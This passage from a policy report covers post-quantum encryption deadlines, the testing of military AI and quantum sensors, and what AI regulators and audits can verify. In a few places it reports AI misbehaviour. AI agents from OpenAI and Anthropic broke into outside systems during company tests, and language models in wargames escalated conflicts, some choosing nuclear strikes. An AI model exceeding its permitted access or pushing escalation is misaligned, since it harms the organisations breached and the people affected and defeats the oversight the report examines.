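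The damage depends partly on how a system manages its keys, according to a Europol report described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats*. In some older systems, one RSA key protects every connection to a server for years, so a few days' work to break that key could expose all the recorded traffic. Europol recommends "forward secrecy", which uses a fresh key for each connection. If breaking an elliptic-curve key takes about an hour, as Pappalardo and colleagues estimate, one machine could then open roughly 8,500 recorded connections a year, which is still enough for a state that knows which ones it wants.

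### Changing the encryption

The alternative to finding the machine is to make it matter less. *Post-quantum cryptography* is encryption that runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three standards in August 2024, and governments have since set dates for adopting them:

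| | Early step | Most important systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Plans by October 2026 | Keys by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 |
| UK | Find vulnerable systems by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| EU | National plans by end of 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |

In an order of June 2026, President Trump set the American dates for the most important systems. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) describes NIST's final timetable, which allows the old encryption methods after 2030 only at the owner's risk and bars them after 2035. New US national security systems must support the new methods from 2027. The EU's dates are recommendations because member states decide their own encryption rules.

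Agencies get an extra year for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Attackers can't forge a signature until they have a working quantum computer, but they can already record exchanges of secret keys and break them later.

Forecasts disagree about when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption, so it is unclear whether these dates are early enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, reports that experts consider such a machine unlikely within ten years, according to The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026). DARPA thinks a useful quantum computer is more likely than not by 2033, though a useful machine may not be able to break codes. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US energy department, calls the 2031 deadline "way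 too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. NIST says earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard. Counting from 2024, this change would finish between 2034 and 2044, so meeting even the 2035 deadline would require nearly the fastest pace of those earlier changes.

The new methods might also fail. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached a late round of NIST's competition, in about an hour on a single ordinary processor core. France and Germany therefore favour hybrid schemes, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

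### Checking that the old encryption has gone

A claim that systems no longer depend on vulnerable encryption is easier to check than most compliance claims because the systems' owner usually wants to know whether it is true. The owner first has to find out where the encryption is. According to FedScoop's *Federal agencies take ‘most important’ first step with inventorying cryptography*, a White House budget official said in December 2023 that the civilian government had "a comprehensive inventory" covering its critical systems, while admitting that it wasn't perfect.

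GAO then audited 24 agencies between February 2024 and September 2025. Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity* reports that only one had a complete, prioritised inventory. Twenty-one had partial inventories, one had barely started and one had nothing. Eighteen said they lacked the expertise. None had tested the new encryption in its own systems. These results show how far behind the agencies were before the June 2026 order, and don't cover any progress since.

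No one has a reliable figure for the cost either. The White House has given Congress a $7.1 billion estimate for priority systems, but it is based on agency figures that the agencies admit are not fully accurate, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: Federal Agencies Haven’t Fully Prepared for PQC Transition*. Only five agencies used automated tools to compile or check their inventories.

Auditors could sample devices as inspectors sample racks. One department told GAO that its network supports more than 4 million devices, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*. If 1 per cent still used the old encryption, the same 299 random checks would probably find at least one. But that 1 per cent would be more than 40,000 devices, and most agencies' lists are incomplete.

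The new encryption also has to work correctly. US agencies must use cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that does the encrypting) that an accredited laboratory has tested and a joint US-Canadian programme has certified. Makers have commonly waited more than a year for a certificate. If the wait were 18 months, a module submitted after June 2029 would miss the first deadline. A certificate doesn't show that anyone has switched on the new method. Many systems fall back to the old method when the other computer doesn't support the new one, so a tester has to check which method each connection used.

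Progress has been much faster on the public web, where browser makers and a few large hosting companies can switch on new encryption for millions of people. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it carried used post-quantum methods to agree on encryption keys. Adoption of post-quantum signatures is far behind. Outsiders can't measure adoption this way in the government systems that hold the most sensitive secrets.

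### Agreements between states

Proposals for international quantum agreements are mostly modest. Krelina suggests that states explore rules on research transparency and on monitoring offensive uses, and build confidence by sharing data and running joint trials, chiefly of quantum sensors. The Stimson Center, a US security think tank, says that nuclear verification developed around uranium, the world's most regulated material, while newer technologies have scattered supply chains.

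A ban on code-breaking quantum computers would be very hard to verify. The same machine could break codes or simulate molecules, so the parties would have to limit either its size or its use. A size limit would soon be out of date. Inspectors couldn't check its use by saving the machine's state partway through and repeating the calculation, as they might with AI training, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. They could read the logs of the ordinary electronics that control the qubits. In Pappalardo and colleagues' design, breaking one RSA-2048 key takes about ten runs of nearly eight hours each, which would be difficult to hide without falsifying the logs. But the logs would also expose the owner's legitimate work, and inspectors could read them only for machines they know about.

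States could instead promise to declare their largest machines, admit visitors and announce major results. This would reduce the risk that one government mistakes another's commercial programme for a secret one, since the two look similar from outside, but it would do little to rule out a hidden machine. A promise not to record foreign traffic would provide even less assurance, because copying a signal usually leaves no trace.

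Agreements on changing encryption are easier to check, because anyone can connect to another country's public servers and see which encryption methods they offer. Internal networks would still need audits by someone the other parties trust. In September 2026 a G7 working group urged governments to adopt national plans and write post-quantum requirements into their security rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, G7 Urge Post-Quantum Cryptography Action*. But governments have mixed motives, because their intelligence agencies may prefer that foreign systems change slowly. A government can still change its own systems without a rival's consent, and each system it changes reduces what a hidden quantum computer could read.

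## Testing AI and quantum sensors for military use

A defence ministry does not need a rival's consent to test the weapons it buys. Armed forces have long tested rifles, aircraft and missiles. AI makes testing harder because a supplier can change how a weapon behaves by updating its software.

### From requirement to retest

Suppose an army wants a drone that finds tanks. It first writes a requirement that the supplier's product must meet. "Finds tanks reliably" is too vague to test. A testable requirement might be that, in daylight and at up to 3 kilometres, the drone must detect at least 90 per cent of tanks and mistake no more than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a tank.

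The supplier then hands over its evidence, such as test records, a description of the training data and a list of known failures. Government engineers repeat some of the tests in a laboratory, often with recorded or simulated images. In the field tests that follow, called *operational testing*, ordinary soldiers use the drone in conditions close to combat while other soldiers try to hide from it or jam it.

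Operational testing takes time, and commanders may not want to wait. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reports that the Army planned to field its Dark Eagle missile in 2026, but the Pentagon's test office didn't expect to have enough data to judge its effectiveness until after tests in March 2027.

Lawyers also review the weapon. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined but reviews weapons under its own rules. To review the drone, the lawyers need the testers' figures on how often it mistakes a bus for a tank. If the testers worked only in open desert, the lawyers have little basis for approving the drone's use in a town.

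Once the drone is in service, the army records what the drone reports and how often operators overrule it. If they start overruling it more often, the enemy may have changed its camouflage. The supplier sends a software update, and the testers repeat the old tests to make sure the update hasn't broken anything. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for new testing after such changes, including changes that result from machine learning.

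### Why learning systems strain this sequence

The formula for random inspections gives a rough estimate of how much testing the drone needs. To be 95 per cent confident that it mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, testers must show it about 3,000 civilian vehicles, and it must mistake none of them for a tank. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. To be equally confident in each combination of four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, and day or night, testers need 24 sets of tests, with about 72,000 vehicles in total.

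Engineers can test an artillery shell at two temperatures and use physics to predict how it will perform between them. They have no comparable theory for a trained model, which may fail on a combination of snow and shadow that nobody thought to test.

If the supplier updates the software every month, repeating the full set of tests would take 864,000 vehicles a year. Testers therefore have to rely on simulations and recorded images, and use fewer field tests to check that the simulations are realistic. Even the Pentagon lacks some test facilities, and its operational test office, DOT&E, acknowledges gaps in its ability to test long-range attacks that combine several networked systems.

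Many military systems will also depend on commercial models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies. A ministry that buys such a system may never see the model's weights or training data, and the AI company might replace the model after the ministry has tested it. A contract can lock the version and require notice of any change, but a locked version also keeps its faults. Attestation could help to confirm which version is running.

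Rare failures are especially hard to find in models that advise commanders. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders and another model simulated the consequences of their decisions. All five tended to escalate the conflict, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. In a real headquarters, officers would review a model's advice, but these games had no such review. Even so, if a model recommends a nuclear strike once in 1,000 games, a tester who runs 100 games has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen.

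### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created DOT&E, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after a series of scandals over badly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run their own tests. DOT&E oversees those tests and gives Congress and the defence secretary an independent judgement.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and stop using contractors. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated savings of more than $300 million a year.

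GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
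| Sum of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

GAO counted 126 posts in total for May 2025, so some evidently fell outside these areas. Only 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official gave DefenseScoop a different count of 94 people, 12 of them military. This is why news reports said the office was losing half its staff, although authorised civilian posts fell by about three-quarters.

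The list of weapons programmes that DOT&E oversees also shrank, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had been merged or cancelled, others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight. Despite the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost six, and was still nearly four in January 2026.

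The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, sometimes in fields they didn't know well. They lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They also had less secure office space for classified work.

Fast-track programmes receive particularly little scrutiny. DOT&E received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of the "middle tier" programmes, which skip some of the usual steps to deliver weapons sooner. By February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was using the route more, and that some programmes had started with technology that wasn't ready.

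The cuts have some defenders. GAO says the reorganisation streamlined some processes. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse without making weapons less safe. GAO warns that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it bases this on what DOT&E's remaining staff said, not on a known case of harm.

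The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, though, because a smaller office is less likely to find one. The increase from 30 posts to 45 within months also suggests that the first cut went too far. In August 2026, a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had still not produced any analysis to justify the cuts. In the 2026 defence act, Congress had required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

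Slow testing is a problem, but there are other ways to speed it up. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an earlier report with the same main title, compared Pentagon policy with the methods of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for feedback. These methods suit software that changes every month. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon had carried out none by August, according to the letter to Hegseth.

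On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its public annual reports. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. AI can combine many findings that seem harmless separately, so this is a reasonable concern about future reports, but it is a poor reason to remove old ones that anybody could already have copied. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has reposted the reports and argues that removing them appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified version. Allies that buy American weapons also lose a source of evidence that doesn't come from the seller.

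### An exercise in buying military AI

In 2025, UNIDIR ran tabletop exercises at five regional meetings, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. In each exercise, officials and outside specialists worked through a purchase. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, February 2026) reports the results.

In a fictional scenario, the participants had to procure AI for electronic warfare, a swarm of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance and reconnaissance, and a system to support commanders' decisions. They chose which assurances mattered most for each purchase, then responded to an incident involving the systems. UNIDIR compared their priorities by type of system and by region, and found common patterns and differences.

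It makes sense for testing priorities to vary with the system. Enemies keep changing their signals, so results from testing an electronic warfare system on old signals quickly lose value. Tests of a single vehicle can't show how a swarm will behave. With decision support, the result depends heavily on what the screen shows the commander and how much time the commander has to question it.

The exercise highlighted the importance of design choices, user interfaces, procurement guidelines and documentation, all of which are largely settled before a weapon reaches a test range, often by the supplier. Participants across the regions agreed that companies are decisive because they choose the data, run many of the tests and maintain the system after delivery.

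States at the wider consultations also disagreed about the threats, partly because some have far less technical expertise and data than others. The Latin American meeting covered policing and border security as well as military uses. Many states wanted governments to negotiate on military AI at the United Nations instead of at separate summits like the one these meetings were preparing for.

### Buyers who cannot test

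Many states that buy weapons from abroad cannot check how the software behaves. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a policy brief on African purchasers by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah. It cites a study that found the African Union and 19 African countries acquired 167 drone systems with autonomous features between 2000 and 2024. Some of these may not use AI, since a drone can follow a fixed program without it.

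The buyers rely on what suppliers tell them about how a system picks targets and when it holds fire. Gor and Yeboah want African states to agree on common contract terms. A supplier would have to:

- declare the system's autonomous functions and the limits on its targeting
- give the buyer access to test evidence
- report incidents and significant changes
- allow checks at delivery and after each update

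The buyer could suspend or end the contract if the supplier's claims turned out to be false.

The terms are sensible, but a supplier with other customers might refuse them. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?*, Turkey controls nearly two-thirds of the world market for armed drones. A small country buying alone has little influence over such a large seller. If many African states insisted on the same terms, a seller that refused would lose much more business.

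Gor and Yeboah propose that regional assessors test sensitive systems under controlled access, and that people have a protected way to report targeting errors. They cite the African Commission on Nuclear Energy as a precedent for sharing the work. The precedent is only partial, because that commission can rely on the IAEA's inspectors and no equivalent body inspects weapons software. Regional technical capacity is also low. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, says that most regional centres in the African Union's early-warning system lack the capacity to use AI tools.

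The assessors could begin by taking a delivered drone to a range, showing it targets and civilian vehicles the supplier hasn't seen, and counting its mistakes. This is much simpler than reading code. It wouldn't find every hidden function, but it would give the buyer its own figures to compare with the supplier's.

### What inspectors could measure on a missile

A state that buys a weapon can test it on a range, but a rival state usually can't. Arms control inspectors have therefore looked for physical features they can measure without taking the weapon apart.

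The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz describe the two as identical from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, and three produce a different pattern from one. Inspectors could therefore use a neutron detector to tell the missiles apart without opening them or learning how their warheads worked.

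Two drones can also look identical even if only one has software that lets it fire without human approval. Unlike the missiles, they may contain exactly the same parts, and the owner could change the software in minutes after the inspectors leave.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control and its technical methods are unprepared for military AI. Inspectors have no measurement that reveals harmful behaviour before it happens, and interpretability research is still too immature to provide one.

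### Looking for AI inside a weapon

In *AI Verification*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) starts by asking only whether a weapon contains an AI system and what that system can command, not how it will behave.

His main proposal divides a weapon into zones. Inspectors may examine the "verification zones", which for an armed drone would include the parts that release its weapons. The rest, such as the operating system, stays secret in "quarantine zones", which inspectors assume contain AI. They then trace every route an instruction to fire could take to the weapons. The drone passes if such instructions can come only from a human operator, through parts that inspectors have examined, and fails if any could come from a quarantine zone.

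A short program called a checkpoint could control the traffic between zones. It might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but block any order to fire. Inspectors would then have to understand one small program instead of the whole drone.

Inspectors could also open the relevant part of the drone and look for AI chips. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first look, because ordinary processors can run AI too, particularly in small drones. The method has probably become less useful since he wrote. Even phone processors now include AI circuits, so inspectors would find them in many parts with innocent uses.

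Inspectors could catch later changes by comparing the code's hash with that of the approved version at each visit. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so inspectors would have to re-examine the verification zone after every update to it. Mittelsteadt also suggests fitting a device that monitors the faint electromagnetic radiation electronics emit when they run code. An unusual pattern might mean somebody had changed the software. Inspectors would need a reference reading from an approved weapon, and its owner would have to let them attach the device.

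These proposals weaken the claim by Fujimoto and Benz, but don't refute it. Inspectors might be able to use them to verify a ban on weapons that fire without a human command, at least if engineers had designed the weapons with separate zones. Mittelsteadt admits that the parts of current systems are often too interconnected for this, and that opening them to inspection could help hackers. He calls his report "a list of possibilities, not answers" and leaves engineers to find out whether they work, so inspectors who had to start now would be unprepared.

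The proposals also wouldn't work for the AI models in the wargames. If a model recommends a target and an officer approves it in two seconds, a human has still given the order to fire, so the weapon passes the inspection. To enforce a rule about the quality of human control, inspectors would need evidence such as how long officers take to decide and how often they reject the model's advice. That evidence is in military records, and a rival is even less likely to let inspectors read those than to let them examine a drone.

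### Quantum sensors in the field

Quantum sensors measure motion, gravity or magnetic fields by detecting how these affect atoms. Armed forces want to use them to navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals, and to find hidden objects such as tunnels and submarines. Claims about these sensors are generally easier to test than claims about AI, because testers can often compare a sensor's reading with a known answer.

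To test a navigation system in flight, testers put a satellite receiver on the same aircraft but withhold its data from the system. After the flight, they compare the two records of the aircraft's path. In April 2025, the Australian company Q-CTRL reported trials of this kind for a system that matches magnetic field readings to maps of magnetism in the Earth's crust. In the air, its position error was 11 to 46 times smaller than that of a high-grade inertial system, which works out its position from its own movements. The smallest final error was 22 metres. In a road vehicle, the error was seven times smaller than the inertial system's.

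These are strong results, but the company was testing its own product, and the multiples are easy to misread. An inertial system's error grows during a flight, while map matching keeps correcting the position estimate. If an inertial system drifts by 1 kilometre an hour and a magnetic one is always 50 metres out, the magnetic system is 20 times better after one hour and 60 times better after three, although neither sensor has changed. A buyer should therefore ask for the error in metres after a stated time. The buyer should also choose the route, because the magnetic system can't work well where the magnetic maps are poor.

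Some trials test only whether the equipment can operate outside a laboratory. In May 2024, a British team flew an optical atomic clock and a cold-atom device on a test aircraft. The flights showed that this delicate equipment could operate in the air, but not that it could be used to navigate accurately. Vibration and stray magnetic fields can ruin a sensor's performance, and DARPA began a programme in 2025 to make quantum sensors that withstand them.

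A French trial published in 2018 made a more direct comparison by putting a cold-atom gravity sensor and a commercial one on the same ship in rough seas. The quantum sensor was more precise, with an error below one-millionth of normal gravity. Both instruments were exposed to the same waves, so sea conditions probably don't explain the difference.

One of the best public results for detection comes from the University of Birmingham. In 2022, its researchers reported that a quantum gravity sensor had detected a tunnel 2 metres across, with a signal eight times as strong as the noise. But the tunnel was close to the surface, and the researchers already knew where it was.

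The magnetic disturbance from a submarine weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be about 1,000 times as sensitive to detect the same submarine from ten times as far away. Even then, background noise from waves, rocks and the aircraft carrying the sensor can hide the signal. A sensor's sensitivity in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its range at sea.

A convincing trial would be blind. A submarine would be present on some runs and absent on others, and the sensor's operators wouldn't know which. Testers would count both the detections and the false alarms. If the sensor detected the submarine on all ten runs where it was present, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. More of these runs would narrow the range, but each one needs a submarine and its crew, so a state without submarines would have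 to borrow one or rely on another navy's results.

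## What regulators can demand and check

AI regulators depend on the powers the law gives them or on companies' goodwill. They buy nothing from the companies they oversee, so they can't withhold payment as a defence ministry can when a weapon fails its tests. The EU can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros, but the British and American testing bodies can't force one to hand over documents.

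### Four authorities compared

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain's AISI ran cyber tests that supplied much of the public evidence on recent models. China's lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration.

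| | EU AI Office | US CAISSI | UK AISI | Chinese authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require documents | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Test models | Yes | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Yes, for many public services |
| Enter premises | Not under the rules on models | No | No | Yes, under data law |
| Fine | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher | No | No | Yes |
| Stop a release | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | No | Can refuse registration or suspend a service |
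| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or more in its AI safety unit | No published figure | More than 100 (2025) | No published figure |
| Yearly budget | No separate figure for enforcement | Up to $10 million | About $80 million | No published figure |

The British budget in the table is an estimate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The $10 million is itself a maximum, since the spending agreement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* provides "up to" that amount. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, and the wider AI budget request includes 34 new posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The $27 million would still be about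 a third of the British figure.

Besides its money problems, the American centre has had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job in April 2026, within days of starting, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials will move to the White House. ABC News found people who think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, and others who fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Outsiders can't judge which is happening while the centre keeps its findings secret. A bill to give the centre a basis in law passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

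Other parts of the US government have much stronger powers. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when it suspects that a company has deceived or harmed consumers. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that US export restrictions halted Anthropic's Mythos model because of its cyber capabilities. But these are general powers that officials have applied to AI, and they don't provide regular checks of every powerful model.

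China's rules, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for AI services offered to the public that could sway opinion. Officials can ask where a provider's training data came from and how its algorithms work. Under the accompanying technical standard, providers must test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Most of the questions concern forbidden or harmful content, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into networks. The rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

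The EU has the widest powers over models but few people to use them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press counts of the people watching the most advanced models are slightly lower, at 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), 37 (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*) and 35 (a researcher's estimate cited by Dagens PS). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 across the two units that enforce the Act.

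DARPA has about seven full-time reviewers for each quantum company in its programme. At that rate, 40 people could cover fewer than six AI developers. Dagens PS says that the AI Office will probably need more than 150 people for the strongest models, and that EU pay scales make hiring slow. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people. These may be the same posts as those in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The Commission expects to fill about 40 posts over 2027, but may postpone or stop recruitment once it knows its budget.

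### From a request to a fine in Brussels

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. A case can go through four steps:

1. **Request.** Under Article 91, the Office asks the developer for documents and other information. It must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 allows the Office to test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
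3. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with the rules. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can demand extra safeguards. It can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.
4. **Fine.** The Commission sends its preliminary findings, hears the company's reply and then decides. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

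The Commission can impose a fine before completing the second and third steps if a company refuses access or gives a misleading answer. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is more likely to have seen the letters, because his firm represents model developers. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that in investigations of finished AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Act's stricter rules for models make failure to comply with a request grounds for a fine.

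According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. The first asked how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how developers monitor them after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. It asked for the summaries and for details of how they respect copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the first report of the requests, said Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

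By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 firms, some of them Chinese, Arab48 reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). According to the article, the replies were about safety and security. If Mondaq is right, many of them were about training data, and the EU has questioned far fewer companies about safety than the number suggests.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that the EU AI Office questioned about safety. During the summer, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic models had entered the systems of three organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

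Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because it regulates models that companies place on the EU market, while the agents were taking part in the companies' own tests. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Models on sale before August 2025 have a transition period until August 2027, so which duties apply to a model can depend on its release date.

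A company's answer to a request is still its own account. To test that account, the Office can interview the company's staff, take reports through its confidential whistleblower channel, and consult its advisory panel of 60 scientists. But only an evaluation under Article 92 would let the Office's own testers see whether the model behaves as the company claims.

### What state laws let an outsider check

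The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so several states have passed their own laws.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments that explains how far outside evaluators took part. Anyone can compare what a company promised in its framework with what it reports at release, but the company keeps the test records and can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small fraction of one per cent of the EU's maximum for the company with €20 billion in turnover.

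New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its publication duties are similar to California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. That office could come to know the companies well, as bank supervisors know banks, whereas California mostly waits for reports.

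Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, which large developers must have every year from 2028. Auditors can examine the records behind a published summary, which the public cannot. The law's value will depend on who qualifies as an auditor. In October, California passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

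### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promised to:

- monitor its models during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works and fix any problems
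- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls
- give a committee of independent board members oversight of both sets of reports

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it provides for no penalties, no supervising agency and no government certification. It also doesn't specify what auditors must test or who they will be, so a company could hire a friendly consultant for a week and claim to have kept its promise, and nobody could use the text to prove otherwise.

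The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, which might fill the gap. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would put many of the same principles into law.

Progress since September has been slow. ABC News reported on 8 November that the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies do. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, has 120 days from 4 October, until the start of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. In June, Trump also ordered a voluntary scheme for checking models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting with the companies about the scheme in August. Outsiders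 haven't seen the scheme's rules, so they can't check whether a company is following them.

Two companies had already promised something more demanding. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and can watch a model develop, instead of testing a nearly finished one for a few days. There is little public evidence so far of how either company has carried out its pledge. A sceptic should ask for the evaluators' names, the systems they can access, and the contract terms on publishing their findings.

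### What makes an audit worth believing

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and calls the answer a giant loophole in the Accord. This is the right question, although her firm sells AI assessments and would profit from a rule that only accredited firms may do the work.

An AI auditor that also helps a developer design its safeguards would have a conflict of interest, because it would be evaluating its own work. Enron's auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had the same conflict. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to inspect the auditors.

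Independent auditors are of little use without access to a company's records. Bill Wright, of the data-storage company Everpure, argues in MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that auditors need records of what data trained a model, how the model changed and what it did after release. His company sells storage for such records, but his point is sound. An auditor who sees only written policies can confirm that a company has a rule against AI agents reaching the internet, but not that the agents obeyed it.

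Auditors also need agreed standards. Accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue, but AI testers still disagree about how many attempts and tokens a model should get in a fair test. Until they agree, an auditor's report should be as specific as the wording suggested earlier for a negative finding on cyber skills.

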